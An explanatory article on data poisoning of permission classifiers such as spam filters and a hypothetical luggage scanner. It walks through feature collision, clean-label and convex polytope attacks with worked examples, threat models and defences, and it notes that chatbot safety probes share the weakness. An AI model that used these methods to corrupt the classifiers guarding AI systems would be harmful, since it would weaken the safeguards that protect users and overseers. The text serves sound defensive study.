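# Data poisoning that makes a classifier allow prohibited inputs: how small training-set changes do it and how to defend against them

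## How training data decides what a classifier allows

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the examples from which a machine-learning model learns. It matters most when the model is a *permission classifier*, a trained model whose output decides whether an input is allowed or refused. Spam filters, malware detectors and the filters in front of chatbots make this kind of decision. A training procedure derives the classifier's rules from examples, so anyone who can change the examples has some influence over the rules.

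*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical security system that sorts images of luggage. An attacker wants it to classify one particular prohibited bag, the *target*, as safe, but can make only slight changes to a small part of the training images. A person checks the whole training set, notices nothing odd about the altered images and correctly labels them "safe", because they do show safe bags. The trained scanner passes the operator's usual tests and, once installed, works correctly until it lets the target through. The attack is hard to detect because neither checking the labels nor testing the scanner reveals it. The paper's experiments used photographs of animals and everyday objects instead of luggage.

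### From labelled examples to a boundary

Supervised learning starts from N labelled examples, pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) in which xᵢ is an input written as numbers and yᵢ is the right answer, here "allow" or "refuse". For the scanner, xᵢ is a long list of pixel values. The model is a function F(x, θ), where θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. A loss function L measures how far an output is from the right answer, and training looks for the θ that makes the average loss small:

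(1/N) Σᵢ L(F(xᵢ, θ), yᵢ)

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient and repeats this many thousands of times. Every training example contributes to the gradient, and a poisoner can influence training only through the contributions of the poisoned examples.

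Suppose a simplified scanner reduces each bag to two numbers, x₁ for the amount of dense material and x₂ for clutter, and computes a refusal score s = 2x₁ + x₂ − 2. It refuses a bag when s is above zero. The line 2x₁ + x₂ = 2 is its *decision boundary*, which separates allowed bags from refused ones. A prohibited bag at (1, 0.6) scores 0.6, so the scanner refuses it.

Now take one training step on a safe bag x, using the standard logistic loss, which for an example labelled "allow" is log(1 + eˢ). The step changes the score of any other bag x′ by

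−α · σ(s) · (x·x′ + 1)

Here α is the step size, σ(s) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) is the probability of refusal that the model currently gives the safe bag, and x·x′ is the overlap between the two descriptions, found by multiplying their corresponding numbers and adding the products. Suppose α is 1 and the safe bag, correctly labeled, is at (0.2, 0.8). The prohibited bag's score drops by 0.31 × 1.68, about 0.52, to 0.08, so the scanner still narrowly refuses it. If the safe bag were instead at (0.5, 0.8), also correctly labeled, the score would drop by 0.45 × 1.98, about 0.89, and the scanner would allow the prohibited bag.

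Real training takes smaller steps than this, and the prohibited examples counteract the effect. But training on an example labelled permitted still makes a model more likely to allow inputs that it represents with similar numbers.

In a deep neural network, those numbers are an internal description of the image, which successive layers compute from the pixels. Only the last layer draws the boundary. The space of these descriptions is called the *feature space*, and distance in it need not match how similar two images look to a person. An attacker can therefore alter a photograph of a safe bag slightly, so that it still looks like a safe bag but its description is close to the target's. This technique is known as feature collision.

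### Four ways to get a prohibited bag through

Four attacks on the scanner have similar names and get mixed up a lot. What separates them is what the attacker touches, and when.

| Attack | What the attacker alters | When | Are the training labels right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The prohibited bag itself | At the checkpoint, after training | Yes |
| Label flipping | The labels of some training images | Before training | No |
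| Clean-label poisoning of one target | A few images of safe bags, slightly | Before training | Yes |
| Planted trigger | Some training images, then the prohibited bag | Before training and again at the checkpoint | Depends on the variant |

A *poison* is a training example that an attacker has added or altered to change what the model learns. An evasion attack changes only the input to be classified. In 2004 Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, appended common English words to a spam message. With 100 words added, the filter SpamBayes passed 943 of 1,000 variants as legitimate mail, while another filter, CRM114, caught them all. This was evasion, because neither filter had learned anything from the added words. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, nevertheless reviewed the experiment as a case of poisoning, so the term can mean either kind of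 attack in the older literature.

Label flipping is the crude method. Geiping and colleagues point out that an attacker with no constraints would simply add the target to the training set with the wrong label. For the luggage scanner, that means adding a picture of the prohibited bag marked "safe", and a reviewer who looks at it will catch the error.

A *clean-label poison* carries the label that an honest reviewer would give it. So that the label still fits, researchers usually limit the changes to an image with a *perturbation bound* (ε), the most that any pixel value may change. The classifier receives the target unaltered, but the attacker has to choose that target before training.

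A *trigger* is a pattern planted in training data that changes the classifier's decision when someone later adds it to an input. For the scanner, it might be a sticker on a bag. The attacker has to both poison the training data and later add the trigger, but doesn't need to know in advance which bag will carry the sticker. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, divides trigger attacks into "dirty-label" attacks, which attach false labels to the planted examples, and "clean-label" attacks, which don't. The term "clean-label" describes how a poison looks, not what it is for, so *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy published by the US standards institute NIST, lists clean-label poisoning both among attacks that make a system unusable and among attacks that make it give a wrong answer.

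### The early attacks

Spam filters were the first targets, because they retrain on mail that strangers send. A *false acceptance* is a prohibited input that a permission classifier allows, such as spam that a filter delivers, and a *false refusal* is a permitted input that it blocks, such as legitimate mail. Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004), in *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, mixed common English words into spam so that a filter trained on it would treat ordinary vocabulary as a sign of spam. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, made SpamBayes unusable by adding 101 messages, each containing a whole dictionary, to a training set of 10,000. Before smoothing, SpamBayes scores a word by the share of spam containing it, divided by that share plus the share of legitimate mail containing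 it. If there are 1,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs in 2 spam and 10 legitimate messages scores 0.17, which makes it a sign of legitimate mail. Adding 20 spam messages that contain the word raises its score to 0.68. When every added message contains a dictionary, the scores of tens of thousands of words rise this way at once.

The 1% figure is the *poison budget*, the number or share of training examples the attacker can alter or add. It counts messages rather than words, which makes the attack look a little more efficient than it was. At 2% of messages, the attack mail contained more than six times as many words as all the original mail.

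Four years later, *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used calculus instead of hand-picked words to design the poison. A support vector machine is a classifier that separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them. The attack copies a training image, flips its label, and then repeatedly changes the image slightly in the direction that most increases the retrained classifier's error. In the example runs, on pairs of handwritten digits with 100 training images, one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) classifies this as a clean-label attack, which can't be right because the attack flips a label.

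The spam attacks made filters block too much, and the 2012 attack raised errors in general. None of these training-time attacks was built to get one chosen prohibited input allowed. Nelson and colleagues assumed that every attack message would enter training as spam, but noted that attack messages labelled as legitimate might be more powerful and could put spam in the inbox. The luggage attacker does the equivalent by poisoning the permitted class.

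### Why a good accuracy score proves little

An attack that greatly lowers a classifier's accuracy is usually easy to notice. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained three simple classifiers on 8,000 small images and tested them on 2,000 others. When they gave 20% of the handwritten-digit images random wrong labels, the accuracy of logistic regression (the kind of model in the toy scanner) fell from 90.1% to 83.0%, a drop that would make anyone who compared the two figures suspicious. The same mislabeling can be harder to notice in other classifiers. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost less than one percentage point.

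They then tried a trigger, stamping a white square on 5% of the training digits and relabelling those images as zeros. Logistic regression now classified one more test image correctly than it had before the attack, but it also classified 98.6% of nonzero digits as zeros when they carried the square. This 98.6% is the *attack success rate*, the share of trials in which the attacker's chosen input gets the attacker's chosen decision. A person looking through the training images could have found the attack, because the squares were visible and the labels were false. Measuring accuracy on the ordinary test set could not reveal it, because none of those images had a square.

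An attack on a single target is even harder to detect from test accuracy. If the scanner's test set had 10,000 bags and the target were one of them, a wrong decision on it would lower accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point, well within the noise between two training runs. The target won't be in the test set anyway, because the attacker has no reason to hand it over for testing. Geiping and colleagues state that targeted poisoning leaves validation accuracy, the score on held-out examples, unaffected. Qiu concludes that a defence that discards training examples which lower accuracy has almost nothing to measure when the poison is aimed at one target.

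Papers label this divide inconsistently. Geiping and colleagues call an attack "availability" if it lowers accuracy in general and "integrity" if it changes the decision on chosen inputs. Nelson and colleagues use "integrity" for attacks that let spam through and "availability" for attacks that block legitimate mail, whether or not the attack is targeted. Their attack that blocks one competitor's bid is therefore an availability attack by their own definition but an integrity attack by Geiping and colleagues' definition. It is safer to state which error increases and on which inputs.

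### Two error rates

The false acceptance rate is the share of prohibited inputs that the classifier allows. The false refusal rate is the share of permitted inputs that it refuses. Accuracy combines the two, weighting each by how common that kind of input is in the test set, and prohibited inputs are usually rare. If 10 bags in 10,000 are prohibited, a scanner that allows every bag is 99.9% accurate but has a false acceptance rate of 100%.

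The spam experiments show how much overall accuracy can hide, since poisoning moved false refusals and false acceptances in opposite directions. Stern and colleagues had 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. In the version of the filter that used every word, their percentages work out to a rise in false refusals from about 87 messages to about 235, and a fall in false acceptances from 2 to none. They added the poisoning words to the test spam as well as the training spam, so the fall in false acceptances isn't purely an effect of training. Graham-Cumming produced the opposite effect by flooding a filter with spam messages that each contained a single made-up word. The filter correctly labelled them as spam and trained on them, which diluted the evidence attached to every genuine spam word. The share of spam it caught fell from 99.80% to under 97%, while its false refusals also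 fell. Accuracy on the 10,075 test messages dropped by about one point, but missed spam rose fifteenfold. The attack took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 spams delivered, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical.

An operator who watched only accuracy, or only complaints about missing mail, would have judged the second filter roughly as good as before. Operators are also more likely to hear about safe inputs that are blocked than prohibited inputs that are allowed. A traveller whose safe bag the scanner refuses will object on the spot, but nobody reports a prohibited bag that got through.

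Some classifiers have a third outcome, such as the "unsure" verdict in SpamBayes, and anyone reporting results has to state how those cases were counted. Nelson and colleagues counted legitimate mail marked "unsure" as nearly as bad as blocked mail, because users end up reading through it anyway. If a scanner sends doubtful bags to a human inspector, a prohibited bag in that queue becomes a false acceptance only if the inspector passes it.

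A reported false acceptance rate should also come with the number of prohibited examples in the test, which may be tiny. If a scanner refuses all 10 prohibited bags in its test, its true false acceptance rate could still be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence level; with 300 bags and no misses, the upper limit is about 1%. These limits apply only to bags like those in the test, and an attacker chooses a target or trigger to be an exception. Researchers therefore measure the effect of triggers separately. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports the share of malicious inputs carrying the trigger that the model classes as benign, apart from its accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The poisons in that study are in labelled examples that the model consults during use, not in a training set, but an auditor of an ordinary permission classifier can measure the same share for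 any trigger they already suspect.

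## Listing who can change the training data and what they know

An operator can start defending a classifier before learning how any attack works, by listing everyone who can change its training data. The list needs separate entries for each source of examples and each source of labels, because different people often control them. Each entry records who can add, edit or relabel examples, and whether anyone would notice the change. The operator has to trace each source to its origin, because a company that buys images from a supplier also depends on wherever the supplier got them.

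Some people who can't open the training set can still change what is in it, and they are easy to leave off the list. *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) simulated attacks on a classifier that predicts which software flaws hackers will exploit, partly from Twitter posts about each flaw. The training examples come from public databases of flaws, which the attacker can't add to. But anyone can post about a listed flaw and so change some of the numbers that describe it. Outside services that supply such numbers belong on the list too.

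### The main routes

Web scraping exposes a training set to the most strangers. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that anyone who buys an expired domain name can serve a different picture at the old address. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of each dataset they examined for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, which lists 408 million images, that is about 40,000 pictures. To find out whether people still downloaded these datasets, they bought six expired domains per dataset, returned an error instead of a picture, and logged the requests. They counted over 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

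To test whether controlling some images is enough for a successful attack, the researchers also simulated one on their own copy of LAION-400M. They replaced 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, without changing the captions, and trained a model on the result. In 60% of trials, the model put a chosen image in the category they wanted. In a second experiment, they got the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion to classify a chosen image as unsafe more than 90% of the time. That filter is a permission classifier, but the attack caused a false refusal, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the same method would get a prohibited image allowed.

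Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already done this to two of the datasets and found none. The only domain that looked suspicious belonged to a speculator who was serving advertisements.

After they warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include a cryptographic hash for each image, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. A downloader can recompute the code and discard any picture that doesn't match. The protection is real but has gaps:

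- Someone has to check the hashes. Two older face datasets already had them, and nearly all third-party download tools ignored them.
- Harmless changes such as resizing also break the match. Of the 3.3 million images in one dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.
- A hash shows only that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer recorded it. If it was already poisoned then, it will pass.

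Three more datasets came out after the first version of the paper, all without hashes.

Wikipedia is also vulnerable, because its snapshots follow a predictable schedule. Its operators copy the English edition twice a month, taking the articles in a predictable order, and many training sets use these copies. Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about half an hour when a given article would be copied. A malicious edit made just before then stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it minutes later. The researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of articles this way, though they expected bans and limits on editing to keep the real figure lower. They suggested copying the articles in random order, or delaying the release of each snapshot while moderators review recent edits. Retraining a classifier on a fixed date also helps attackers time their changes.

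Users who submit training data control the input, but whether they also control the label depends on the system. If a mail filter accepts a user's "not spam" click as the label, that user can mislabel messages. In malware detection, antivirus tools or engineers normally assign the label. Even so, when Suciu and colleagues added features of malicious apps to harmless Android apps, 89% of the altered apps passed as harmless on the scanning service VirusTotal.

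A labelling firm, by contrast, can usually change labels but not inputs. INSS, an Israeli security research institute, lists annotation pipelines among the places where an attacker might get in. Sending a sample of the work to a second firm should expose many false labels, but it won't expose clean-label poisons, whose content has been changed but whose labels have not. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators inspected examples from 16 attacks and missed over 86% of the clean-label poisons.

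Periodic retraining turns ordinary use into training data. *Machine Learning in Access Control* (Nobi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes models that learn from logs and access histories whether to grant a request. Anyone whose requests reach the log can add examples, and if the operator assumes that every request without a complaint was legitimate, a patient attacker can get those examples labeled "allow" just by avoiding complaints. The NIST taxonomy (Vassilev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from industrial plants, where attack detectors often retrain on operating data because normal readings drift. An attacker can imitate the signals of a corrupted sensor during retraining, and the detector will then miss the real attack. A web firewall that learns from its own traffic is vulnerable to the same method.

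Insiders can often add, edit and relabel training data, and they know the most about the system. Official guidance deals with them mainly through record-keeping. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the FBI and other agencies, recommends a log of data changes that people can add to but not rewrite. It also recommends that whoever revises the data sign the revision cryptographically, and that the operator verify the database before each training run and stop if the check fails. This makes secret changes much harder. But a signature identifies who made a change and doesn't show that the change was harmless, so an honest employee may unknowingly sign for a supplier's poisoned file.

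The NSA also recommends handling user feedback as securely as the original training data, which would cover several of these routes. It treats slow changes in performance as probable ordinary drift and abrupt ones as probable tampering. That distinction is less useful here because an attack on a single bag may not change measured performance at all.

Operators who start from a network that someone else trained also inherit that developer's data sources, and usually cannot inspect them. The NSA suggests asking the developer to certify that the training data contained no *known* compromised data, which does little to rule out poison that nobody has found. In March 2026, agencies from at least eight countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), issued broader advice. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) covers bought-in data,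 models, software, hardware and services. According to TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance*, the advice is meant to help buyers decide what to ask of vendors. For a permission classifier, one obvious question is who could have edited the training examples before delivery.

### Writing the threat model

A threat model describes what one attacker wants, what they can change and what they know. Without a threat model, a claim that a classifier "resists poisoning" is too vague to test.

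NIST sorts attackers' goals into disrupting a system (availability), making it give wrong answers (integrity) and extracting private information. It also lists six capabilities. Four are control of the training data, the model, the source code and the inputs at the time of use. The fifth is the ability to query the model. The sixth, "label limit", is really a restriction, because it means the attacker can't choose the labels. The luggage attack is an integrity attack with control of some training data and a label limit. An attacker who can also alter the bag at the checkpoint belongs in a separate threat model.

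The list should give both the poison budget and the perturbation bound (ε) as numbers. For example, Han and colleagues consider an attacker who alters 500 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and leaves every label unchanged. Their defender doesn't know how many images the attacker altered, what the target is, or what ε was. This is realistic, because researchers use ε to approximate a change too small for a reviewer to notice, and an attacker has no reason to stay within that bound if nobody looks at the images.

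What the attacker knows is harder to put a number on. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker knows everything about the system, black-box if they know almost nothing, and gray-box for anything between. Suciu and colleagues split up that middle range with their FAIL model, named after four headings:

- Features: which of the measurements that describe an input does the attacker know about, and can they see the exact values?
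- Algorithm: do they know the type of model, how the operator trains it, or its parameters?
- Instances: do they have the real training examples, some of them, or only similar ones?
- Leverage: which features can they change, and what else changes as a result?

They then measured how much each gap in knowledge or control weakens an attack, using StingRay, a poisoning attack they designed. The attacker starts with permitted examples close to the target, makes them slightly more like it, and tests them on a copy of the classifier that the attacker has built. If the poisoned examples work on the copy, the attacker uses them against the real classifier. The attacks targeted an Android malware detector with 545,333 features and an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the share of all attempts that worked on both the copy and the real classifier.

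| What the attacker had | Malware detector | Image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge and control | 50% | 70% |
| Knowledge of only some features | 3–12% | 63–71% |
| The wrong algorithm, settings or network design | 33–35% | 65–67% |
| Some or all training examples different from the operator's | 21–29% | 62–69% |
| Control of only some features | 32% | 70–78% |

Hiding features from the attacker worked very well for the malware detector. An attacker who knew a fifth of the features expected 79% of attacks to succeed, but only 3% did. Hiding features made little difference for the image classifier, even when the attacker couldn't see the outer two-thirds of each picture. Keeping the network design secret didn't help much either. Secrecy would therefore probably do little to protect a luggage scanner, which also works from images.

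The image results assume that the attacker has a lot of access. The attacker poisoned updates to a network that the operator had already trained, and supplied from 4 to all 32 of the images in a batch. That is plausible for a system that keeps learning from small batches of new inputs. An attacker who can only scatter a few poisoned images through a large training set has a harder job, and these percentages don't apply to that case.

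Leverage mattered a great deal in another of their simulations, of a classifier that predicts which organisations will suffer a data breach. The attack succeeded 63% of the time in one version and 5% in a version where the attacker could influence fewer of the features. Suciu and colleagues suggest drawing features from unrelated sources, so that no one attacker can change them all. For example, if a scanner also weighed each bag on a separate scale, someone who can edit only the images would have less influence over the decision, provided that the weight affects it.

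### A threat model for the luggage scanner

Suppose an operator retrains its scanner twice a year on 100,000 images. It buys 20,000 of them from a supplier as ordinary image files and saves the rest from its own checkpoints. An outside firm labels all 100,000 by eye, and the network's design is public. An employee of the supplier and a traveller who often uses one of the checkpoints each want to get a bag containing a prohibited item through.

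| Entry | Supplier's employee | Frequent traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | One chosen prohibited bag allowed | The same |
| Access | Can edit image files before delivery | Can add images by carrying bags through |
| Poison budget | Up to 20,000 images (20%) | Perhaps 50 images (0.05%) |
| Perturbation bound | Whatever the labellers would overlook | Not applicable: can't set pixel values |
| Control of labels | None | None |
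| Features | Knows that the input is the pixels | Knows the same, but never sees the scans |
| Algorithm | Can train a copy of the public design | The same, with suitable images |
| Instances | Has a fifth of the training set | Has none of it |
| Leverage | Every pixel of the supplier's images | The contents of the traveller's own bags |
| Would anyone notice? | Probably not: the operator has no hashes of the originals | Probably not: the bags really are safe |

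The employee is in a strong position to carry out a clean-label attack. They can make the small, calculated changes to the files that this attack depends on, and their lack of control over labels hardly matters. They can also start building a practice copy of the scanner from the supplier's own images. They still need a picture of the target that resembles what the checkpoint scanner will produce, which may be the hardest part to get.

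If the supplier's machines signed each image as they captured it, and the operator rejected every file that no longer matched its signature, the employee couldn't get any edited images into the training set. This works only if the employee can't use the signing key or interfere with the machine before it signs.

Signatures would not stop the traveller, whose images are genuine. The traveller's attack is difficult because rearranging shoes and chargers in a suitcase gives only very crude control over the image, and without seeing the scans the traveller can't tell whether it is working. But nothing in the table rules the attack out. The operator could rule it out by never training on checkpoint images, but the scanner would then fall behind as the contents of people's luggage change.

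Both of them also need to know which bag they want to get through before the operator finalizes the training set. Otherwise they have to wait for the next retraining.

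## How altering one permitted example can let a prohibited one through

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, introduced feature collision. The attacker picks a target t and a *base example* b, which is an ordinary permitted image, and looks for the image x that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

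Here f(x) is the representation of x in feature space, the list of numbers that the network's last layer receives. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers.

A small ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² means the poison is close to the target in feature space. A small ‖x − b‖² keeps its pixels close to those of the base example, so an honest reviewer will still label it as permitted. Raising β gives more weight to ‖x − b‖², so the poison looks more like the base example but is further from the target in feature space.

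The search starts from the base image and alternates between two steps. The first changes the pixels slightly, in the direction that most quickly brings the image's features closer to the target's. The second blends a little of the base image back in. This can work because a deep network may turn tiny changes across many pixels into a large change in its features.

The attacker has to know f, meaning every layer of the network except the last, but doesn't need to see the rest of the training data. Shafahi and colleagues consider it realistic that an attacker would know f, because many people build classifiers on well-known public networks. If the luggage scanner's operator had built its classifier on one of these networks and trained only the last layer, the supplier's employee could download f.

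### A scanner with two features

Suppose the scanner represents each bag with two features and computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Here, unlike with the refusal score used earlier, a positive score means "allow". The training set has one permitted bag at (1, 0), labelled +1, and one prohibited bag at (−1, 0), labelled −1.

Many pairs of weights fit these two labels exactly. Gradient descent on squared error, started from zero, ends at the pair with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights), which is w = (1, 0). The attacker's target, a prohibited bag at (−1, 2), scores −1, so the scanner refuses it.

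Now the attacker adds one poison at (−1, 1.9), correctly labelled +1 because it is an image of a permitted bag. To fit it, the weights must satisfy −w₁ + 1.9w₂ = 1. The first weight must stay at 1 to fit the two original bags, so the second becomes 2/1.9, or about 1.053. The original bags' scores don't change, but the target's score is now −1 + 2 × 1.053, or about 1.1, so the scanner allows it.

The poisoned image still looks permitted because its pixels barely change. Suppose each feature is computed from its own 500 pixels by adding the brightness of some and subtracting that of others, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Moving a permitted image from (1, 0) to (−1, 1.9) means changing the features by 2 and 1.9. Spread over 500 pixels, each change is about 0.004 per pixel, or about one step on a 0-to-255 brightness scale.

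The attack didn't reduce accuracy because both original bags have a second feature of zero, so training can give that feature any weight without changing how the model classifies them. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) proved a related result in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. If the honest data have no component along the poison's direction, a linear model makes the same predictions on honest data whether or not it was trained with the poison. Their attacker also adds a trigger to the input later, so the proof doesn't cover an unaltered target.

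Suppose the operator adds one more prohibited bag to the training set, at (−1, 2.1). No linear rule can fit all four bags, because the poison lies on a straight line between two prohibited ones. The least-squares fit is w ≈ (0.948, 0.448), which gives the target a score of about −0.05, so the scanner narrowly refuses it again. A second copy of the poison is enough to make the scanner allow the target.

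| Training set | Weights | Target's score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two original bags | (1, 0) | −1 | Refuse |
| With one poison | (1, 1.053) | 1.1 | Allow |
| With one poison and the nearby prohibited bag | (0.948, 0.448) | −0.05 | Refuse |
| With two poisons and the nearby prohibited bag | (0.928, 0.617) | 0.31 | Allow |

The target was vulnerable because the training set lacked examples near it. The size of the training set mattered little. A million more bags at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) would have left the single poison just as effective, since the weights (1, 1.053) fit them all. Adding one prohibited bag in the right place protected the target better. An operator who wants to protect the scanner this way needs correctly labelled prohibited examples close to the boundary, where permitted and prohibited bags are hard to tell apart, and enough of them to outweigh the poisons an attacker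 could add.

That is much harder with thousands of features than with two. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) explains why for linear models. With many dimensions, randomly chosen honest examples lie almost at right angles to one another, so each has little influence on the weights in any particular direction, but an attacker can point every poisoned example the same way. Hoang's experiments suggest that training on fewer features limits the harm poisoners can do, though it also limits what the model can express. Hoang's attacker can also choose false labels, which the luggage attacker can't.

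### One poison against a frozen network

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on *transfer learning*, in which a developer reuses a network trained on other data and trains only its last layer or layers on new data. The developer freezes the earlier layers, so training doesn't change the feature space the attacker used to design the poison.

"Poison Frogs!" tested the attack on InceptionV3, a public image network, with a new last layer trained to tell dogs from fish using 900 photographs of each. It ran the attack 1,099 times, each time with a different test image as the target and one poisoned image in the training set. Every attack succeeded, compared with 57% for an earlier method by Koh and Liang on the same task.

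When the poisoned classifiers made these mistakes, they also gave the wrong class a high probability, with a median of 99.6%. Accuracy on the test images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%, and by at most 0.4 points. The average drop is about two extra errors in 1,099 images, and one of those errors is presumably the target itself.

The attack still worked every time when the researchers replaced the β term with a strict limit, allowing each pixel to change by at most 2 brightness levels out of 255. It also worked on all 100 targets they tried after adding cats as a third class.

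They measured the angle between the decision boundaries of the clean and poisoned classifiers. The poison had rotated the boundary by 23 degrees on average, mostly during the first pass through the training data. In the two-feature scanner, the single poison rotates it by about 46 degrees. The boundary could turn this far with almost no loss of accuracy because, as before, the clean photographs left many directions in feature space nearly empty.

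The perfect success rate depends on the last layer having more weights (2,048) than there were training examples (1,801, including the poison). Under that condition, training can generally fit every example, even an oddly placed one, without getting any of the others wrong. Shafahi and colleagues say that 100% isn't generally achievable. The luggage operator's 100,000 images would far outnumber the weights in a last layer of that size, so a single poison might well fail there.

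The attack's success also depends on the target. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) retested feature collision on a different frozen network. It worked on 28.4% of the targets that the network had classified least consistently during clean training, but on only 1.2% of those it had classified most consistently. The least consistently classified targets are probably already close to the boundary.

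Some permission classifiers are still built on frozen networks. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes linear probes, small classifiers that detect harmful content in a chatbot's output from numbers the language model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses similar classifiers for detecting misuse. A probe trained on examples from outsiders has the same basic weakness as the dog-and-fish classifier, but the success rates for photographs are weak evidence of how often an attack on a probe would succeed. Text has no equivalent of changing a pixel by one brightness level, so an attacker would have to find a natural-looking message whose description is close to the target's.

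### Why training every layer resists the attack

Shafahi and colleagues then attacked a small network that sorts CIFAR-10 photographs into ten classes. This time they trained every layer, starting from weights the network had already learned rather than from random values.

Poisoning the training set with a single image failed. The image was a photograph of a frog, altered until it overlapped with a target aeroplane in feature space. Retraining hardly moved the decision boundary, and the altered image ended up back among the frogs while the target stayed among the aeroplanes.

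The poison had relied on flaws in the early layers, which turned a nearly invisible change in the pixels into a large change in the features. Retraining corrected those flaws. Because the poison was labeled "frog", gradient descent adjusted the early layers until they gave it the features of a frog. In the two-feature scanner, the equivalent correction would change how the features add up the pixels, so that a change of one brightness level no longer moves a permitted bag from (1, 0) to (−1, 1.9). The last layer then doesn't need to change. If the early layers are frozen, training can't correct them and can fit the poison only by rotating the boundary.

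To get around this, the researchers blended a faint copy of the target into each base image before optimising it. With a 30% blend, the poison still exploits flaws but also contains real features of the target, which the early layers can't remove as easily. The researchers also made many poisons from different base images, so that the network would have to learn to separate all of them from the target at once.

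With about 50 poisoned images, roughly 0.1% of the training set, the attack made the network classify a bird as a dog in about 60% of trials. There were only 30 trials at each setting, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%. The attack succeeded more often with more poisoned images and less often with a fainter blend. Removing any one of the optimisation, the blend or the variety of base images made it unreliable.

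These attacks worked differently from the one on the frozen network. Retraining moved the description of the target, a bird, in among those of the dogs, along with the poisons that resembled the bird. The boundary moved by only a fraction of a degree.

The attack succeeded more often on targets far from the rest of their class. It worked on 70% of the 50 aeroplanes that the network had classified correctly but with the least confidence, compared with 53% of randomly chosen targets. This fits the two-feature scanner example, since an unusual aeroplane has few other aeroplanes near it.

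The blend makes the poison much easier to see, because it can change a pixel by up to 76 brightness levels, where the frozen-network attack needed only 2. Shafahi and colleagues say that the blend isn't noticeable for some targets, and that an auditor who doesn't know the target and never sees the poisons side by side probably wouldn't flag them. That seems plausible for one blurry dog in a large collection, but less so for 50 pictures containing the same bird. The blend may be harder to spot in X-ray images, where overlapping objects already look translucent. But a labeller who recognised the faint shape of a prohibited item would mark the bag as prohibited, and the poison would then work against the attacker.

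### Surrounding the target

Feature collision also tends to fail when the attacker doesn't know which network the operator uses. A poison that lies next to the target in the feature space of the attacker's network may lie some distance from it in the operator's, and the boundary can pass between them. The attacker can try to match the target in several networks at once. But Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, found that this constrains each poison so much that recognisable parts of the target start to show. In one of their examples, almost a whole fish appeared in a picture of a hook.

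Their alternative, the *convex polytope* attack, places several poisons around the target instead of on top of it. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, using nonnegative weights that add up to one. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is usually a triangle. A linear classifier's score for a weighted average of points is the same weighted average of their scores. If the classifier allows every poison, their scores are all positive, so it must also allow anything inside the poisons' hull. In the two-feature scanner, the target (−1, 2) is midway between poisons at (−1.5, 2) and (−0.5, 2). If the poisons score 0.2 and 1.0, the target scores 0.6.

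Conversely, if the target is outside the hull, some linear rule allows every poison and refuses the target. The same geometry can help the defender, because any linear rule that refuses the prohibited bags at (−1, 0) and (−1, 2.1) must also refuse the target, which lies between them.

Zhu and colleagues designed the poisons on 18 substitute networks they had trained, then tested them on eight networks with different weights, some of which also had designs not among the substitutes. When only the last layer was trained, the training set had 500 images, and five of them (1%) were ships altered to make the network classify a particular frog as a ship. Feature collision succeeded at most half the time on each network, while the convex polytope attack came close to half or exceeded it on most. When every layer was trained, surrounding the target only in the last layer's feature space almost never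 worked. Surrounding it in several layers at once succeeded more than 60% of the time on designs that were among the substitutes, but still did badly on GoogLeNet, which was not.

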